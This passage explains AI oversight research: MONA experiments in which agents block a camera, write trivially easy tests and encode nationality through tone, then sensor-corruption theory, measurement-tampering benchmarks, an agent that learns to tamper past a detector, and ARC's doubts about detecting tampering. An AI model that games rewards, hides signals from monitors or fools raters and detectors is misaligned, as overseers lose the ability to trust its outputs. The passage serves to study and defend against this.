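In one experiment, an agent pushes boxes into a hole while a camera watches. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The camera ends the episode when it detects the first box, unless the agent has blocked the lens with the other box. If blocking the camera takes 20 extra steps, the agent loses 0.2 points but gains 1 point for the second box. With ordinary training, the agents learned to block the camera. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole sees no use in it.

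The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. Ordinary training produced correct but trivially easy tests, followed by poor programs. MONA used the same rewards for each step and produced lower observed scores but better results on hidden tests. The researchers had first instructed the model to program badly because it was already too good at the problems, and they think this subtly affected its learning.

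In the remaining experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decision.

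The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can create a hidden signal between steps, but weaker evidence that the model learned to hide the signal because a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone as the signal. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality.

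#### What MONA leaves open

MONA does not prevent misbehaviour that is rewarded within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A flattering reply can also earn immediate approval. The model gains nothing by preparing to deceive the overseer later, but it still gains by making the current step look better than it is.

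Shorter steps limit the damage one step can do, but they require more judgments. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. They also found that approval must not depend on outcomes. When they let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval, the first model learned to influence the copy through its tone, and the hidden signal returned. A more powerful forecaster could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score, leading the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why it would do well.

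MONA's main drawback is the loss of good strategies that nobody understands in advance. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned it. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most misbehaviour before it does serious harm.

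Approval also has to be good enough to guide the system. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between ordinary training and MONA in the camera experiment, then replaced the ideal approval with overseers that had to learn what to approve. With the best of these overseers, the agent showed no reward hacking, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Such a design therefore can't be judged by its rate of reward hacking alone, because an agent that does very little will rarely hack its reward.

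### Redundant sensors

An amplifier has only one measurement of its output, but a controller with several sensors can use some to check the others. Control engineers study how many false readings such a system can tolerate, because an attacker who breaks into a power grid or a water network may take over some of its sensors.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, gave an exact answer for linear systems. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the plant's state. At each step,

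x(next) = Fx

y = Hx + e,

where y is the list of sensor readings, F describes how the plant changes and H describes what the sensors measure. The attack e is zero for honest sensors and can be anything at all for corrupted ones. The controller knows F and H, but not which sensors the attacker controls.

Suppose the attacker controls at most q sensors. The controller can always recover the true state if and only if any two different states would produce different uncorrupted readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observations.

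An example with q = 2 shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose only four sensors can tell states a and b apart. The plant is in state a, and the attacker makes two of those sensors report what they would report in state b, while the other two correctly indicate a. The readings would be exactly the same if the plant were in state b and the attacker controlled the other two sensors, so no calculation can tell which pair is false.

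The condition is also sufficient. If two different states fit the readings, each with at most q corrupted sensors, then every sensor outside those two groups agrees with both states. The two states would therefore give different readings on at most 2q sensors, which the condition rules out.

Even if every sensor can tell two states apart, the controller can be sure of recovering the true state only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. With five thermometers in one room, it can tolerate two false readings, because the other three will still agree on the true temperature. With four, it can tolerate only one. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems can reach this limit if the controller observes them for long enough. The sensors don't have to measure the same thing, because the plant's dynamics relate their readings. For example, a series of position readings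 can show that a speedometer reading is false.

The guarantee holds only if the controller knows the plant's equations and the attacker keeps to the same set of sensors. When there are many sensors, finding the smallest corrupted set that explains the readings can take an impractical amount of computation. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method, but it guarantees the right answer only under a stricter condition. Noise makes the problem harder because even uncorrupted sensors no longer agree exactly. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) shows that, with three noisy sensors and one attacker, a controller can still find two sensors that are safe to use together. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the theory to attackers who also interfere with the commands sent to the plant.

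If these conditions hold, a designer can deal with false readings separately from the rest of the control problem by first reconstructing the state and then using an ordinary controller. This requires more than twice as many sensors as the attacker can corrupt.

#### Why copies do not count

The theorem depends on how many sensors are corrupted, however they became corrupted. An attacker who has to break into each sensor separately may find it hard to reach half of them, but an AI system can write one persuasive explanation that reaches every rater who reads it. If the explanation fools 60 of 100 raters, the uncorrupted ones are in the minority.

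A majority vote, like a second judge, gives no protection against mistakes that all the judges share. If an answer has a 20% chance of fooling each of nine judges, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time when their mistakes are independent. When all nine are copies of one model, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so the eight extra copies add cost without adding protection.

Nine people who read the same forged test log are relying on one measurement. A developer could get a separate one by having someone use the program without reading the log or the assistant's explanation. The two measurements are independent only if the system cannot corrupt both with a single action.

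### Detecting tampering

When a system falsifies every measurement, they all agree, which is normally a sign of success. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a model's internal activity can distinguish tampering from real success.

One of their four datasets consists of short computer programs that store a diamond in a vault. A "robber" and a "protector" take turns altering the vault, and three measurements check whether it contains something shiny enough, something hard enough, and something that prints as "Diamond". In one program, the protector's code makes the vault always report the right shine and print the right word, and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

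The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to make it predict where the diamond really was. They divided the examples into a trusted set, simple enough to rule out tampering, and an untrusted set, in which some successes were fake but not labeled as fake. They scored the detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 50%.

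In one method, researchers trained a detector to recognise the model's internal activity when two measurements indicated a diamond and the third did not, which probably meant that tampering had been tried and had failed. Another method looked for whatever distinguished untrusted successes from trusted ones, on the theory that fake successes would look stranger than real ones.

| Dataset | What the detector had to find out | Result |
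|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond was still there | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether the money was real | Detecting evidence of tampering worked best, but was far from perfect |
| Rewritten texts | Whether a text met a certain condition | Two methods beat simple baselines |
| Short programs | Whether a program that passed its tests was correct | No new method improved on simple baselines |

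The last dataset most resembles a problem developers face today, and the methods did worst on it. The model also had trouble predicting the test results, so the failure may be due more to the difficulty of the task than to the methods. None of the datasets came from a system that had learned to tamper, because the researchers created the mismatches themselves. They also used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters. The method requires access to the model's internal activity and a set of examples that are certain to be free of tampering.

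Later work has looked for evidence in what models write. *Prompt optimization*, for instance, changes a model's written instructions instead of its parameters, so anything the model learns may be readable. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) measures how often, when a model with optimized instructions has cheated, a language-model judge can confirm that the instructions or the model's reasoning mention the trick. This method checks for gaming as well as tampering, and it does not require access to the model's internal activity.

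#### Detectors as targets

A detector can lose its value if training rewards a system for getting past it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering in REALab, and it caught every tampering episode when they tested it on a separate agent that had learned to tamper. They then penalised a new agent whenever the detector fired. The new agent eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Its overall tampering rate was 84%, no better than the 78% for ordinary training.

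For this reason, developers often keep some measurements out of training altogether, so that the system gets no reward for learning to evade them.

#### Could tampering be impossible to recognise?

A more basic difficulty is telling why an AI system's prediction is right. If the system correctly predicts that a plan will make the sensors show happy people, this might be because the people will be happy, or because the plan will feed the sensors convincing fake data. These are different mechanisms, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to show that a detector can always tell different mechanisms apart by examining the system's calculations. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives only about a 20% chance that some version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

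Its best illustration is a test for prime numbers. To test a number n, pick a smaller number a, raise it to the power n, and divide by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass every time. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17), which passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

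Someone who tests random numbers will hardly ever find a Carmichael number. But someone who searches for numbers that pass the test and also have a property that is rare among primes may find almost nothing but Carmichael numbers. Similarly, a system that searches for plans with good predicted readings could find plans that tamper with the readings, even if it doesn't represent the difference between tampering and success.

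The analogy is imperfect, because mathematicians eventually found fast tests that tell Carmichael numbers from primes. ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known method could efficiently tell apart. It doubts the claim because the claim is so sweeping, and because the better tests would have been hard to discover automatically from the weaker one. If the claim is false, the problem extends well beyond detectors. Studying the system's internals would not reveal a difference that no efficient method can find, and ARC thinks debate would fail for the same reason.

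One of ARC's fallback plans is to build so many different sensors, and test them so thoroughly, that tampering becomes harder than doing the job. Other AI systems could help find the weaknesses. Investigators could reject any plan whose record looked avoidably suspicious, without having to prove that tampering had occurred. But if every reading ends up in one data centre, a system that takes it over can corrupt them all. ARC also worries about depending on a world where the most capable systems would tamper if they could, and only the strength of the defences stops them.
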